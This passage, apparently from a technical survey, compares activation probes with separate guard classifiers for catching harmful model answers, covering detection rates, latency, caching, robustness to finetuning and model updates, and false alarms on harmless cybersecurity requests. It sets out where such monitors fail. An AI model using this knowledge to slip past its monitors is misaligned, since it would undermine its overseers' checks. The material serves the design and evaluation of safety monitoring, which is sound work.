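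*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends adding a check question to the text and then probing the hidden states, if there is enough compute to do so. Instead of a question, Zhang and colleagues add the formatting tokens that normally open the model's turn. Their probe caught nearly 100% of harmful answers in progress and flagged 0.4% of XSTest prompts on Gemma-2-9b-it. After the model was finetuned on harmful data, the probe still caught about 90%. Each check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, whereas a guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds to process 10,000 tokens.

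### When a separate classifier is preferable

That speed comparison assumes that the guard model rereads the whole answer. A guard can instead keep its own KV cache, and Cunningham and colleagues report that caching makes continuous checks practical. The guard still takes extra memory, but a provider can share one guard among many customers' models, whereas a check built into the weights must be present in each customer's finetuned model.

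A customer's finetuning also can't change a separate classifier, which may be why the classifier beat the trained check in Jiang and Pan's tests. If it reads only text, it also keeps working when the developer changes the main model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on the hidden states of one particular version, so the developer has to test the probe after every update and perhaps retrain it. A developer who uses another company's model over the internet may not have access to hidden states or token probabilities, and can then use only a separate classifier or a written verdict.

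Text classifiers can also raise fewer false alarms on single requests. Alfano and colleagues tested 1,000 harmful cybersecurity requests and 750 harmless ones. At their stricter setting, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.00% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%. If 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful, the probe would catch about 68 and wrongly flag about 2,000, while Kimi K3 would catch about 58 and wrongly flag about 130. The estimate of 130 is rough because Kimi K3 flagged only one of the 750 harmless requests. But if a service refuses every flagged request, catching about ten more harmful ones may not justify refusing well over a thousand more harmless ones.
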